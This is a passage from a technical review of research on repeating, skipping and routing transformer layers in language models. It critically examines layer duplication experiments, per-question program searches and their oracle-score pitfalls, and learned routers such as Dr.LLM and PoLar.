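These percentages are relative to the original score, so a rise from 0.25 to 0.272 counts as 8.8 per cent. Small models score poorly on many BIG-bench tasks, which inflates the relative change. Some tasks also have few questions. The task for which Eyal and colleagues examined attention patterns most closely, picking the odd word out of a list, has 86. For Pythia-160M with its first layer duplicated once, the paper reports the gain on this task as 7 per cent in one place and as a rise from 0.25 to 0.34, or 36 per cent, in another. BIG-bench scored the answers by likelihood,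 so the models did not have to generate text.

Their second experiment involved training. They added a small module, the Weighter, that mixes the outputs of the original layer and its copy:

output = w · (output after the copy) + (1 − w) · (output before the copy)

The layers stayed frozen while the Weighter and a new answer-reading head were trained on question-answering examples. The learned w was close to 1 for early layers, meaning the second pass was used almost fully, and much lower for deeper layers. Duplicating a layer with the Weighter never lowered the score, but using a duplicated late layer at full weight often did. This supports the preference for early layers on a different kind of task, though still only in small models.

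Ng's first post prompted Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues to study a single model more systematically in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026). They took the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, either repeated or skipped each of its 666 contiguous blocks of layers (36 × 37 / 2), and scored each version on questions from six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They also computed a next-token distribution at every depth, as the logit lens does, and measured how much the distributions differed from one another.

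Both measurements showed boundaries near layers 6 and 25. Accuracy collapsed when a repeated or skipped block included layers on both sides of layer 6, where the distributions also changed abruptly. Beyond layer 25, the distributions were similar and skipping did little harm. Repeating layers 18 to 22 improved accuracy the most, so the most useful layers to repeat in this model were different from the safest layers to skip.

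Westerhoff and colleagues describe this as a correlation in one model on one benchmark. The gain from repeating layers 18 to 22 is also the largest of 666 results, so it would be smaller on new questions. The boundaries are less affected by this selection, because each depends on a pattern across many blocks.

*There Is No Free Loop* (2026) moved a seven-layer window through the same model and also found positions where repeating the window ruined the model's performance. Results from repeating one block therefore may not hold for repetition in general.

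In most of these results, repeating the last layers hurts performance. Those layers prepare the residual stream for the output matrix, and repeating them feeds them an almost finished prediction, a kind of input they never received in training. Štefánik and colleagues likewise found that successful programs for the grid puzzles never repeated the last two layers. These programs repeated either the first two layers or a band in the middle more often than unsuccessful ones did.

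That last observation suggests that the early and middle results may both be right. Repeating a block that crosses the boundary at layer 6 feeds a middle-layer state back into early layers, but repeating a single early layer does not. Eyal and colleagues repeated only single layers, so they would not have seen the collapse. Their tasks and models were also very different from Ng's. No one has yet compared both kinds of repeat on the same models and questions, using generated answers, so it is unclear which is better in general.

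### Why further passes do harm

Eyal and colleagues found some evidence on the odd-word task that repeating a layer more than once can help further. Adding one, two and four copies of the first layer improved Pythia-160M by 7, 18 and 22 per cent, and more copies brought little further gain. In larger models, extra passes usually hurt. In realberkeaslan's Hacker News thread about the sequel, Ng wrote that adding the same block several times had not helped.

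Štefánik and colleagues measured the effect of extra passes across the whole model. They repeated every block of up to four layers in the DeepSeek model and averaged GSM8K accuracy over all positions. The model had to answer at once, which explains the low scores:

| Extra passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% |
| 1 | 25.8% |
| 2 | 19.2% |
| 3 | 11.5% |
| 4 | 7.0% |

They describe one extra pass as preserving accuracy, but that overstates the result, since the model lost one in seven of its correct answers. That loss is an average over good and bad positions. One extra pass at a well-chosen position is usually tolerable, while four extra passes ruin the model almost anywhere. The difference between positions also helps explain why *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) found that simply repeating middle layers systematically made results worse, although Ng's selected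 blocks improved them.

Štefánik and colleagues forced a block to run eight times to see what goes wrong. The stream moved less on the second pass than on the first, as if it were converging. It then moved further with each pass, mostly along one direction, and ended up five times as long. In the earlier formula, the factor 1 + f′ is greater than 1 in that direction.

Normalisation removes the extra length but not the change of direction. Suppose the stream has a component of 1 along the growing direction and 3 at right angles to it. If the first component grows to 6 while the second stays at 3, the stream turns by 45 degrees. The next layer then receives an input of normal size but in a different direction.

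The researchers next asked whether this turning separates programs that fail from programs that work. A simple comparison would be misleading, because programs with more repeats both fail more often and change the stream more. They therefore built 419 matched pairs from a set of maths problems. Each pair consisted of one correct and one wrong program for the same problem, both with a repeated block, the same total number of layer runs and the same number of repeated runs. They compared the final stream of each program with the final streams that the standard pass normally produces:

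| Measure of distance from normal final streams | Wrong programs | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance (direction only) | 0.261 | 0.187 |
| Mahalanobis distance (sensitive to size) | 13.92 | 13.37 |

Mahalanobis distance counts a deviation as larger if normal streams rarely vary in that direction. The difference in cosine distance was clear, with the wrong program further away in 69 per cent of pairs. The difference in Mahalanobis distance could have been chance. This agrees with the idea that direction matters and length doesn't. When the programs weren't matched, the distance hardly separated right programs from wrong ones.

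Štefánik and colleagues conclude that failed programs push the stream outside the range that later layers can handle. The matched pairs support only part of this. No layers follow the final stream, only the last normalisation and the output matrix, and a program that produces a wrong answer may end in an unusual direction because the answer is wrong, whatever caused the error. Inside the network, the stream was equally abnormal after repeats that corrected an answer and repeats that spoiled one, with a Mahalanobis distance of about 59 in both cases, compared with about 15 for ordinary streams. Helpful repeats can evidently also push the stream out of the normal range temporarily. The outcome may depend on whether the remaining layers can bring it back.

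The second pass also changes the stream in much the same way whether it corrects an answer or spoils one. The average changes in the two cases were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The second pass's change had a cosine similarity of 0.65 with the block's first update, so the block largely adds the same thing again, as in the one-dimensional example. Apparently, some questions need a larger update in that direction than one pass provides, while for others one pass is enough. A fixed repeat will therefore correct some answers and spoil others, and the average gain depends on which group is larger.

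### Taking smaller steps

A second pass with smaller updates might avoid the overshoot. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) treats a stack of layers as an approximate solution to a differential equation, dh/dt = f(h). The simplest way to solve such an equation numerically is Euler's method, which repeatedly replaces h with h + Δt · f(h). An ordinary layer is one Euler step with Δt = 1. Running it twice takes the stream to t = 2, but the later layers were trained on the stream at t = 1.

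Two half-steps use the layer twice but end at t = 1:

- h₁ = h + ½f(h)
- h₂ = h₁ + ½f(h₁)

If f(h) = (10 − h)/2 and h starts at 1, the exact solution of dh/dt = f(h) at t = 1 is 4.54. One full step gives 5.50 and two half-steps give 4.94, so the extra run makes the result more accurate instead of carrying it past t = 1. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* applies seven ways of combining the passes, based on standard numerical methods, to frozen models and reports improvements. These methods can repeat a whole block or each layer within it.

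One weakness of the analogy is that training adjusted the later layers to the result of the full step, errors included, rather than to an exact solution of the equation. In the example, layers trained on 5.50 might do worse with 4.94. And if the layer always adds 4, two half-steps give the same result as one ordinary pass. Smaller steps are safer because they change the result less, but this also limits what they can do.

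### Models trained to repeat layers

Training can remove much of the problem by teaching the layers to process their own output. The idea goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which uses the same weights at every layer. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model by running a shared block of layers a randomly varying number of times. Its scores on reasoning tests rose with more passes before levelling off, whereas the frozen DeepSeek model's scores fell. Later that year, Sean McLeish and colleagues converted existing models to this design by training them further and gradually increasing the number of passes.

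Companies have since built larger models this way. *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists three from October and November 2026:

| Model | Repeated part | Distinct layers | Layer runs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.4 (Z.ai) | Layers 27–54, twice | 78 | 106 |
| Inkling 2 Mini (Thinking Machines Lab) | Middle 12 layers, three times | 24 | 48 |
| A 4-billion-parameter NVIDIA model | Middle 20 layers, twice | 36 | 56 |

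Each design limits the problems that repeating layers causes in frozen models. GLM-5.4 has a separate gate for each pass that controls how much of a layer's update enters the stream, which can prevent overshooting. In Inkling 2 Mini, every pass starts from the output of the first six layers and receives only a gated message from the previous pass. The NVIDIA model adds the output of its first eight layers back in before each pass and controls the length of its updates. These models also repeat much longer blocks than those that worked best in frozen models.

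There is still little public evidence that the extra passes are worth the added compute. Z.ai compares GLM-5.4, which has about 750 billion parameters, to models with two to three trillion, but its announcement contained no benchmark scores for the model, as Maier (2026) points out in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*. *GLM-5.4* (Willison, 2026) quotes Thinking Machines Lab as saying that its repeated layers let the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens. That would save compute if the reduction in tokens outweighed the doubled number of layer runs per token.

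A fair test has to compare models that use the same amount of computation. *There Is No Free Loop* does this with small models of 113 million parameters, all trained on the same 1.5 billion tokens in the same order. The looped model runs layers 4 to 7 twice, with a damped update, and needs 1.22 times as much computation per token. It is compared with models that include an ordinary one given the same total training computation, a deeper one with 16 separate layers, and some that received their loop only after training. For loops added to a pretrained model, the controls include a copy trained without the loop for the same number of steps, and another trained with the same amount of computation. Without these controls, a gain from further training could be mistaken for a gain from repetition. The experiments with frozen models avoid that problem, but Ng and Eyal and colleagues compared their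 longer programs with the original model, which uses less computation per token.

Training a model to repeat layers doesn't by itself make its depth adaptive. GLM-5.4 runs 36 per cent more layers on every token than it would without the loop, however easy the token is to predict.

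## Searching for a better program for each question

Repeating the same layers for every question corrects some answers and spoils others, so giving each question its own program might bring larger gains. In 2025, Li and colleagues tested this with a search they call CoLa (chain-of-layers). For every question, they tried up to 200 programs on a frozen model and checked each answer against the answer key. The search found programs that produced correct answers to many questions the standard pass had got wrong.

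### How the search works

A model with 36 layers has 138 blocks of one to four adjacent layers, so skipping or repeating just one block gives 276 possible programs. CoLa searches for a program using Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known for its use in playing board games. It concentrates a limited number of trials on branches that look promising.

Each node of the tree is a program, and the root is the standard pass. An edit either skips a block of one to four layers or adds up to four extra runs of it. One simulation has four steps:

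1. **Selection.** Start at the root and move down the tree, each time to the program with the highest score.
2. **Expansion.** Make a new program by adding one more edit.
3. **Simulation.** Run the new program on the question. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. (A variant subtracts a little for length.)
4. **Backpropagation.** Add the visit and the reward to the totals of every program on the path back to the root.

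The score is an upper confidence bound:

UCB(P) = Q(P)/v(P) + c·√(ln V / v(P)) − λ·‖P‖/N

Here Q(P) is the total reward from program P and its descendants, v(P) the number of visits, V the number of simulations so far, ‖P‖ the number of layer runs and N the number of layers in the model. The first term is the branch's success rate. The second favours branches with few visits, which keeps the search from settling too early. The third penalises long programs. Li and colleagues set λ to 5, and one time in ten the search picks an unexplored program at random instead of using the score.

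A λ of 5 penalizes program length heavily. In a 32-layer model, each layer run subtracts 5/32, or about 0.16, from a branch's score, while success rates can differ by at most 1. If two branches have been visited equally often, the search picks one that has always failed over one that has always succeeded when the failing branch's program is at least seven layers shorter.

In CoLa, programs that corrected a wrong answer were on average even shorter than those that preserved a right one, which the paper interprets as severe "overthinking" in depth. The penalty may also contribute to this difference. Small edits are often enough to preserve a right answer, but correcting a wrong one may take larger edits, and the penalty steers the search towards larger edits that shorten the program.

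### What the searches found

The CoLa experiments used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The questions came from ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, and from DART-Math, which sorts maths problems into five levels of difficulty. There were 500 questions from each set or level. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the search found at least one correct program:

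| Model | Questions | Standard pass | Skips only | Repeats only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, base | ARC-Easy | 27.8 | 75.4 | 65.4 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3B, base | Maths, level 1 | 7.0 | 27.8 | 26.6 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3B, base | Maths, level 5 | 1.4 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 25.6 |
| Llama 8B, instruct | ARC-Easy | 76.0 | 92.8 | 89.2 | 95.8 |
| Llama 8B, instruct | Maths, level 1 | 10.0 | 44.2 | 30.0 | 84.2 |
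| Llama 8B, instruct | Maths, level 5 | 12.4 | 13.4 | 21.6 | 47.8 |
| OLMoE, base | ARC-Easy | 24.8 | 76.8 | 49.8 | 95.8 |
| OLMoE, base | Maths, level 5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 16.8 |

Li and colleagues report that the search found a shorter program for more than 75 per cent of the questions the model had already answered correctly, and corrected more than 60 per cent of the wrong answers. The published accuracies imply that it corrected 94 per cent of the base 3B Llama's errors on ARC-Easy, but only 15 per cent of the base OLMoE's errors on the hardest maths. Pooled over all six models and seven sets of questions, the share of errors corrected is about 53 per cent, so the reported figure of more than 60 per cent must come from a different way of averaging. Reductions in length were moderate, with even the shortest 5 per cent of working programs using at most about 30 per cent fewer layer runs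 than the standard pass.

Searching over both skips and repeats gave the highest score in every case. This was nearly guaranteed, because a wider choice of programs produces a wider range of answers, and a question counts as solved if any one of them is right. For the same reason, allowing more repeats in a search cannot lower the share of solvable questions.

Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on DART-Math alone, with four models. The new search was larger than the earlier one only in its number of questions. According to Westerhoff and colleagues, it covered between 565 and 1,579 questions per level, but the released code runs 100 simulations per question instead of 200. The search found shorter working programs for 71.9 per cent of the questions that the models had answered correctly and 34.0 per cent of those they had got wrong. So for most of the wrong answers it corrected,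 it did not find a shorter program that worked, which fits poorly with the earlier idea that models fail by overthinking.

Allowing both skips and repeats raised the share of questions Qwen3-8B solved from 42.3 to 92.4 per cent at level 1 and from 8.6 to 44.2 per cent at level 5. Repeats alone did better than skips alone for every model and level. In CoLa, skips alone had done better than repeats alone on both ARC sets for all six models, and the maths results were mixed.

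A search by Štefánik and colleagues also suggests that repeating layers helps. They ran it on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which had to answer without reasoning first. The standard pass solved 24.5 per cent of the problems, and the search found a correct program for 70 per cent. For the first 100 problems, it found 634 working programs other than the standard pass, and all but six of them repeated at least one layer.

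Westerhoff and colleagues rebuilt the search from the two papers, before the code was public, and ran it three times on six models with 10,000 maths questions each. They confirmed that repeats alone do better than skips alone and that combining the two does better still. On every model except Qwen1.5-MoE, most of the solved questions at every level had a program shorter than the standard pass. On Qwen1.5-MoE, 39 to 45 per cent of the solved questions had one.

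One of the 2026 findings depended on the search procedure. Li and colleagues had reported that 57.7 per cent of the segments in working programs consist of a single layer, and suggested that pretrained models favour short, local reuse of layers. In the reproduction, the share was 21 to 38 per cent on five of the six models, but it rose to between 70 and 81 per cent when Westerhoff and colleagues ran the original search code. That code allows an edit of several layers only as the first edit, so every later edit must involve a single layer.

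The original code also uses the same random seed for every question, so all searches begin with the same edits. With Qwen3-8B, the most frequently successful program worked on 60.7 per cent of the easiest questions. When each question had its own seed, that figure fell to 0.9 per cent for the most frequent program, though accuracy barely changed. How often a program appears among the successes therefore mainly reflects how often the search tried it.

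### Right answers by luck

All these figures are oracle scores, so luck can inflate them. Ten random guesses on a four-option question usually include the right answer, and 200 almost always do. Programs for the same model make similar errors, so 200 of them amount to far fewer than 200 independent guesses. But a multiple-choice question still counts as solved if just one program happens to make the model choose the right letter.

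CoLa's results on ARC look very much like this. Standard-pass accuracy on ARC-Easy ranged from 24.8 to 76.0 per cent, but after the search all six models scored 95.8 per cent, or 479 of 500 questions. On ARC-Challenge they scored between 97.4 and 98.2 per cent. If the programs were drawing out knowledge the models already had, the better models should have stayed ahead. The identical ARC-Easy scores suggest that the search can solve almost any question whatever the model knows, except for about 21 that no program could get marked as correct, perhaps because of how the test expected the answer to be written.

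The starting scores were also suspiciously low. The base 3B Llama scored 27.8 per cent on ARC-Easy and 20.8 per cent on ARC-Challenge, where guessing would score about 25 per cent. Its instruction-tuned version solved 13.0 per cent of the easiest maths problems in CoLa, while what appears to be the same model solved 37.7 per cent in the 2026 search. The prompt may partly explain this, because it can change scores by more than most programs do.

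The 2026 prompt told models to put the answer in a box, with "ANSWER" as a placeholder. When Westerhoff and colleagues tried it on their questions, Qwen3-8B copied the placeholder 43.8 per cent of the time. Adding one solved example, "What is 1+1?", raised its accuracy from 22.1 to 33.7 per cent. For Qwen2.5-3B, which had usually run out of space before giving an answer, accuracy rose from 0.1 to 22.6 per cent. Under the original prompt, a program can count as correcting an error merely because it gets the model to fill in the box.

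Westerhoff and colleagues included the solved example in their own searches, which removed most of this problem. It remained for Qwen3-32B, which often started to reason and hit the 50-token limit. At the fourth level of difficulty, its standard pass solved 16.6 per cent of problems with 50 tokens and 70.6 per cent with 1,024. The search found programs for 85.7 per cent at 50 tokens, but for many of those problems the model evidently needed only more tokens.

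A lucky correct answer is less likely on maths problems, since the model has to produce a number or expression instead of picking a letter. But trying many programs partly offsets this. If each of 200 programs had an independent 1 per cent chance of being right, at least one would be right on 87 per cent of problems.

The same arithmetic weakens the evidence that harder questions need more repeats. Li and colleagues found this pattern on three of their four models, and the reproduction found it on five of six. A question "needs" repeats here if only programs with repeats solved it. Suppose that 50 of the 200 programs contain only skips and that repeats give no special advantage. If every program has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, only 0.5 per cent of solved questions will seem to need repeats. If the chance is 1 per cent, as it might be for hard questions, 54 per cent will.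 Hard questions have fewer working programs, so it is more likely that all of those programs contain repeats.

### Checking the programs a second time

A program that reached the right answer by luck should fail when the answer choices are reordered. Štefánik and colleagues tested this on the ARC-AGI puzzles with the DeepSeek model. The standard pass failed on 181 puzzles, and their search found apparently correct programs for 82 of them. They then put the four candidate grids in three new orders and kept only the programs that chose the right grid every time. Only 119 of the 333 programs that the search had labelled valid passed, which left 38 puzzles with a working program.

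The programs that passed are still good evidence of a real effect. Random guessing would pick the right grid in all three orders 1.6 per cent of the time. Among programs that the search had rejected, 1.3 per cent passed (seven of 524), compared with 36 per cent of the supposedly valid ones. The search had found many false corrections, but also some programs that reliably corrected the model's answer.

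A similar check on MMLU-Pro gave worse results. Westerhoff and colleagues searched for programs that corrected Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, then shuffled the options without changing their content. Shuffling barely affected the standard pass, but the programs became less accurate than it. Those programs had mostly fitted the position of the right answer. A program that makes the model favour option C, for example, will correct the answer to every missed question whose right answer is C, whatever the question asks.

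Another check is to sample the answers again. For each of 49 MMLU subjects, Štefánik and colleagues found ten programs using solved examples, then ran them and the standard pass on new questions. They scored these eleven attempts with the ordinary oracle and with their stricter one, which requires two right answers from the same program. They did this at several stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B, three of which appear here (in per cent):

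| Stage of training | Standard pass | Oracle, one draw | Oracle, two draws | If successes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the first pretraining stage | 39.2 | 80.3 | 60.0 | 93.6 |
| Finished base model | 53.3 | 86.6 | 76.8 | 98.6 |
| Final instruction-tuned model | 60.1 | 82.7 | 78.4 | 97.4 |

For the last column, they shuffled each program's right and wrong answers among the questions in a subject. This preserves the program's accuracy but breaks any link between a question and whether the program answers it correctly. After shuffling, more questions have at least one right answer, because the real programs tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. A high oracle score therefore isn't evidence that the programs have specialised in different questions, since unrelated attempts with the same accuracy would score even higher.

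The second draw lowered the oracle's score by about 20 points early in training and by 4 at the end, when the model had become more certain of its answers. Across the stages tested, the reduced score was still 18 to 24 points above the standard pass for OLMo-3 and 6 to 19 points above it for SmolLM3, a smaller model.

Štefánik and colleagues describe the twice-drawn oracle as a conservative floor, because a good program can fail one of its draws by bad luck. That is true of random sampling, but requiring two correct draws doesn't filter out consistent bias. A program that always favours the first option will give the same answer in both draws and be right on about a quarter of four-option questions. Four programs that each favour a different position would together get a perfect oracle score. Changing the order of the options for the second draw would rule this out. Until someone does that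 on MMLU, the 6 to 24 points are a better estimate of how much the programs' answers repeatably differ than of how much more the model knows.

### One menu for every question

If each question had its own best program, a program found for one question should seldom help with another. To test this, Westerhoff and colleagues ranked all programs, including the standard pass, by how many questions each had solved during the search. They made a separate ranking for each model and difficulty level, then ran the top 100 programs on every question.

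On average, 72 per cent of questions were solved by at least one program in this fixed set, compared with 28 per cent by the standard pass alone. To check that the set wasn't just fitted to those questions, the researchers also ranked the programs on 1,500 questions per level and tested them on the other 500, where the figure was 71 per cent.

The individual searches, which built up to 200 new programs for each question, had solved an average of 72.5 per cent. So searching separately for each question gained almost nothing over running the same 100 programs on all of them. A program that rescues a question is usually one of a common stock of small changes, not one tailored to that question. The menus contained a variety of these changes. For example, the 25 best programs for Qwen3-8B at the second level each edited a single block, and the edits were spread across many parts of the model,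 mostly away from the boundaries near layers 6 and 25.

No single edit solved clearly more questions than the standard pass, except on Qwen3-32B, where some edits got the model to answer before the token limit. Each edit helped with different questions and presumably caused wrong answers on others, like model B in the ten-question example.

The menu result still relies on an oracle to pick the program, and 100 sampled answers from the standard pass would also include a right answer to many more questions than a single sample would. Westerhoff and colleagues made the comparison fair by allowing five attempts each. On held-out questions, the five best programs included a right answer 43 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for five sampled answers. The programs did better for every model and level. Changing the layers therefore gives a more useful variety of answers than ordinary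 sampling, but the advantage of six percentage points is far smaller than the gap between 71 and 28 per cent.

### Near misses and fragile corrections

Programs tend to correct small errors more often than large ones. Westerhoff and colleagues had a language model, MiniMax-M2.7, judge how close each wrong maths answer was to the right one in value or form. In every model they tested, the search found a correction about 1.5 times as often for close answers as for unrelated ones. They take this as a sign that programs mostly adjust an answer the model has nearly reached, rather than produce new reasoning. But near misses are also the easiest errors to correct by accident. If the right answer is 12, a small disturbance is more likely to change 13 to 12 than 400 to 12.

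Westerhoff and colleagues also tested whether every edit in a rescuing program was necessary. These programs had about two edits on average. For programs with at least two, they undid one edit at a time and checked whether the answer was still right. Undoing one edit made the answer wrong again in 45 per cent of cases for Qwen3-32B and 67 per cent for Qwen1.5-MoE, with the other models in between. The rate depended much more on the model than on the difficulty of the question.

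This fragility may arise because the edits work together, with one preparing the residual stream for the other, or because the program reached the right answer by chance, so that almost any further change would lose it. Chance alone can't explain the whole result, because the right answer survived the removal of an edit in 33 to 55 per cent of cases.

Those survival rates may be somewhat too high, because Westerhoff and colleagues could only check shorter programs that the search had already run. The search builds more often on programs that have succeeded, so this sample probably contains more working programs than a random one would. Even so, a method that predicts all but one of a program's edits would lose about half of these corrections.

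### What the existence of a better program shows

The searches show that the standard pass is only one of many layer sequences that can produce a right answer. The ARC-AGI check also shows that some programs that correct an error still do so when the question is presented differently. This supports the second of the four claims, that different layers suit different inputs, although the reliable effect is much smaller than the headline figures.

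A question doesn't necessarily need the depth of the program that solved it. If ten programs of different lengths all work, the shortest shows that the model could reach that answer without the remaining layers, but it provides little evidence of how the model normally uses them. Similarly, when a longer program corrects an answer, this shows a need for more computation only if the same number of attempts with the standard pass would have failed. Of the comparisons here, only the one with five sampled answers addresses this, and it covers few attempts.

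The search also doesn't save any computation. To find a program that skips four layers, the model may have to generate 200 full answers, and the full 2026 search took Li and colleagues about a day on 32 A100 graphics processors. Any practical gain depends on choosing the program in advance, without the answer key. They and others later trained networks on the search results to do this.

Having more good programs to choose from can even make that choice harder. Štefánik and colleagues chose a program for each GSM8K problem by how much probability the program gave to the right answers of a few solved examples. Increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 95 improved the oracle's accuracy but lowered that of the chosen programs. The extra candidates made it more likely that at least one would produce the right answer, but also that a bad one would score best on the examples.

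## Routers that choose the layers without seeing the answer

A router, the small trained network that chooses a program in advance, takes very little compute to run. Training one is harder, because questions aren't labelled with the program that suits them. Some routers are trained on the model's ordinary next-token loss, and others are trained to imitate programs found by search.

### Learning from the next-token loss

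In 2024 David Raposo and colleagues proposed Mixture-of-Depths, which trains the router and the model together. Each routed layer processes a fixed number of tokens, for example 256 of the 2,048 in a text, so the total computation is set in advance. The router computes a score w · h for each token from its vector h and learned weights w. The 256 tokens with the highest scores go through the layer, and the rest skip it. The model multiplies the layer's update by the score before adding it to the stream, so training on the next-token loss adjusts w along with the model's other weights.

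A model can't rank its tokens this way while generating text, because the later ones don't exist yet. A small extra classifier therefore learns to predict whether a token would be selected. Mixture-of-Depths models matched ordinary models trained with the same amount of compute, while using less computation per token. But their layers had adapted to being skipped, so this result is only weak evidence about frozen models.

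Training the router from the start doesn't guarantee a gain either. In *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers*, Lawson and Aitchison (2025) trained models with a gate that determined how wide a span of middle layers each token skipped. They hoped to save computation on simple tokens, but at the sizes they tried, the models had no better trade-off between loss and computation than ordinary models with fewer layers.

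Two other methods add routers to an existing model and leave its weights alone. MindSkip (Shwai He and colleagues, 2024) skips only attention parts, so the feed-forward parts always run. It trains the routers on a fine-tuning dataset, with the usual loss plus a term that rewards skipping. FlexiDepth (Xuan Luo and colleagues, 2025) chooses which layers to skip separately for each token. A token that skips a layer passes through a small trained adapter instead, which makes its vector more like the next layer's usual input. The skipped layer still computes the token's keys and values for the cache. The loss again combines next-token prediction with a penalty for using layers.

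*Dr.LLM* reprints results in which MindSkip scored 37.8 per cent on GSM8K and FlexiDepth scored 65.7. Neither method can repeat a layer, and both aim to match the standard pass with less compute. Correcting the model's mistakes requires a different kind of training signal.

### Dr.LLM: a small network for every layer

Dr.LLM gets that signal by searching for programs on questions from ARC and DART-Math and keeping 4,000 of them, one per question. About 30 per cent of these programs gave a better answer than the standard pass, and the rest gave an equally good one with fewer layers. Each program becomes a list that labels every layer as skip, run or repeat.

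Every layer has its own router, which works like this:

1. Split the question's tokens into eight windows and average the stream vectors in each. These are the vectors about to enter the layer.
2. Pass each average through a small two-layer network, which returns a score for skip, run and repeat.
3. Average the scores over the eight windows and take the option with the highest.

The routers choose the layers once, while the model processes the question. The model then uses the same sequence of layers for every token of the answer, so the key-value cache has no gaps.

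About 90 per cent of the labels are "run", 7.6 per cent "skip" and 2.3 per cent "repeat", so a router could do well on ordinary cross-entropy by always running the layer. Dr.LLM uses focal loss to counter this. If the router gives the correct label a probability of p, the loss for that layer is

−α(1 − p)² log p

where α is a weight for the label's class. A "run" label predicted with p = 0.95 has an ordinary loss of 0.051 and a focal loss of 0.0001. For a "skip" label predicted with p = 0.2, the figures are 1.61 and 1.03. Easy "run" labels thus almost vanish from the total. The class weights contribute much less. With 4,000 programs for a 28-layer model, the published formula weights a "repeat" label only about 8 per cent more than a "run" label.

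The routers improved accuracy in all but one case on new questions of the kinds they had trained on:

| Model | ARC accuracy (%) | DART-Math accuracy (%) | Layer runs saved, ARC | Layer runs saved, DART-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, instruct | 73.5 → 74.5 | 35.2 → 38.6 | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Llama 8B, instruct | 88.5 → 89.4 | 38.4 → 41.2 | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3B, base | 48.0 → 49.0 | 11.8 → 15.8 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
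| Llama 8B, base | 22.5 → 23.5 | 17.2 → 20.2 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3B, instruct | 53.0 → 55.5 | 30.2 → 32.4 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 7B, instruct | 94.5 → 94.5 | 45.4 → 46.8 | 0.2% | 1.7% |

Over both kinds of question together, the gains range from 0.9 to 3.2 percentage points. Nearly all the accuracies match a whole number of correct answers out of 200 for ARC and 500 for maths. If the tests were that size, a one-point gain on ARC is two more correct answers, and the maths gains are between 7 and 20. The ARC gains could easily be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the maths gains because all six models improved, although they presumably answered the same questions, so the six results are not fully independent.

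The reported saving of "5 layers per example" amounts to only 0.2 to 4.1 per cent, because it counts layer runs over the whole answer, which often total several hundred. The reported speedups are much larger. Generating 1,000 tokens took 15.3 per cent less time, and the 3-billion-parameter instruct Llama produced 27 per cent more tokens per second when it handled one question at a time. Savings this small can't explain those speedups, so either the routers skipped far more layers in the timing tests or something else differed between the two versions.

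### How far Dr.LLM adapts to the question

The developers measured how often the routers make the same decision for different inputs and found agreement of 80 to 89 per cent, depending on the model. They call this a high consensus, which helps when a computer processes many questions together. But the agreement is high mainly because most decisions are "run". If every decision were an independent random draw with the same shares as the labels, two inputs would still agree 0.90² + 0.08² + 0.02² ≈ 82 per cent of the time. When the routers choose something other than "run", they often do so at different layers for different questions.

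Dr.LLM's programs vary from question to question. To test whether this variation is useful, one could give each question a program the routers had picked for another question, or run the best single program on every question. If accuracy stayed the same, the gain would come from altering the layers, not from matching the alterations to questions. Glavas and colleagues ran a test of this kind with controllers that received a constant input, and these did as well as controllers that read the hidden state.

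In the closest test, *Dr.LLM* gave every router the token vectors from before the first layer instead of the stream entering each layer. Accuracy fell from 38.6 to 30.0 per cent on maths and from 74.5 to 70.9 on ARC. *Dr.LLM* concludes that the routers respond to the model's internal state, not just to the type of question. However, the altered routers also did worse than the model without routers, which scored 35.2 and 73.5. A router can match the standard pass by always choosing "run", so these routers had learned something harmful. The test shows that routers given poor input perform badly, but it leaves open whether a fixed program would have matched the original routers.

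Dr.LLM's comparison with earlier methods may not use the same base model throughout. The scores for MindSkip, FlexiDepth and the others come from the FlexiDepth paper, which used Llama-3-8B. Dr.LLM's own scores on GSM8K and MMLU are identical to those it reports elsewhere for an 8-billion-parameter model labelled Llama 3.2, but that release had no text model of that size. Dr.LLM's model scored 73.2 per cent on GSM8K without a router and 74.9 with one, so the router accounts for only 1.7 points of the 9.2-point lead over FlexiDepth.

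The rival methods also saved more computation. They skipped four of 32 layers, or 12.5 per cent, whereas Dr.LLM saved about 3 per cent with the 8-billion-parameter instruct model on the kinds of question it was trained on. A method that saves less computation should lose less accuracy, so the table can't show which router chooses layers better.

### PoLar: predicting the whole program in advance

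Li and colleagues used the programs from their 2026 search to train a router called PoLar (for "program of layers"). PoLar sets the whole program before the model starts, without using the model's internal state, whereas Dr.LLM chooses layer by layer as the model processes the question. Unlike Dr.LLM, PoLar can also repeat a block of several layers.

The prediction takes five steps:

1. A separate frozen language model with 0.6 billion parameters turns the question into one vector per token.
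2. Each layer of the main model has a learned vector, which acts as an attention query over the question's tokens. The result is a summary of the question for each layer.
3. A small two-layer transformer lets these summaries influence one another.
4. One output gives the probability that a new block starts at each layer. The other gives the probabilities of skipping, keeping or repeating the block that starts there, where "keep" means running it once.
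5. The router cuts the model into blocks of at most four layers wherever the first probability reaches 0.5. A beam search, which carries forward only the most promising partial combinations, then ranks the possible programs.

The loss has a part for each output. With z_i = 1 if a block starts at layer i in the training program and 0 if not, s_i for the predicted probability of a start, and p_i for the probability given to the correct operation, it is

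−Σ [z_i log s_i + (1 − z_i) log(1 − s_i)] − Σ z_i log p_i

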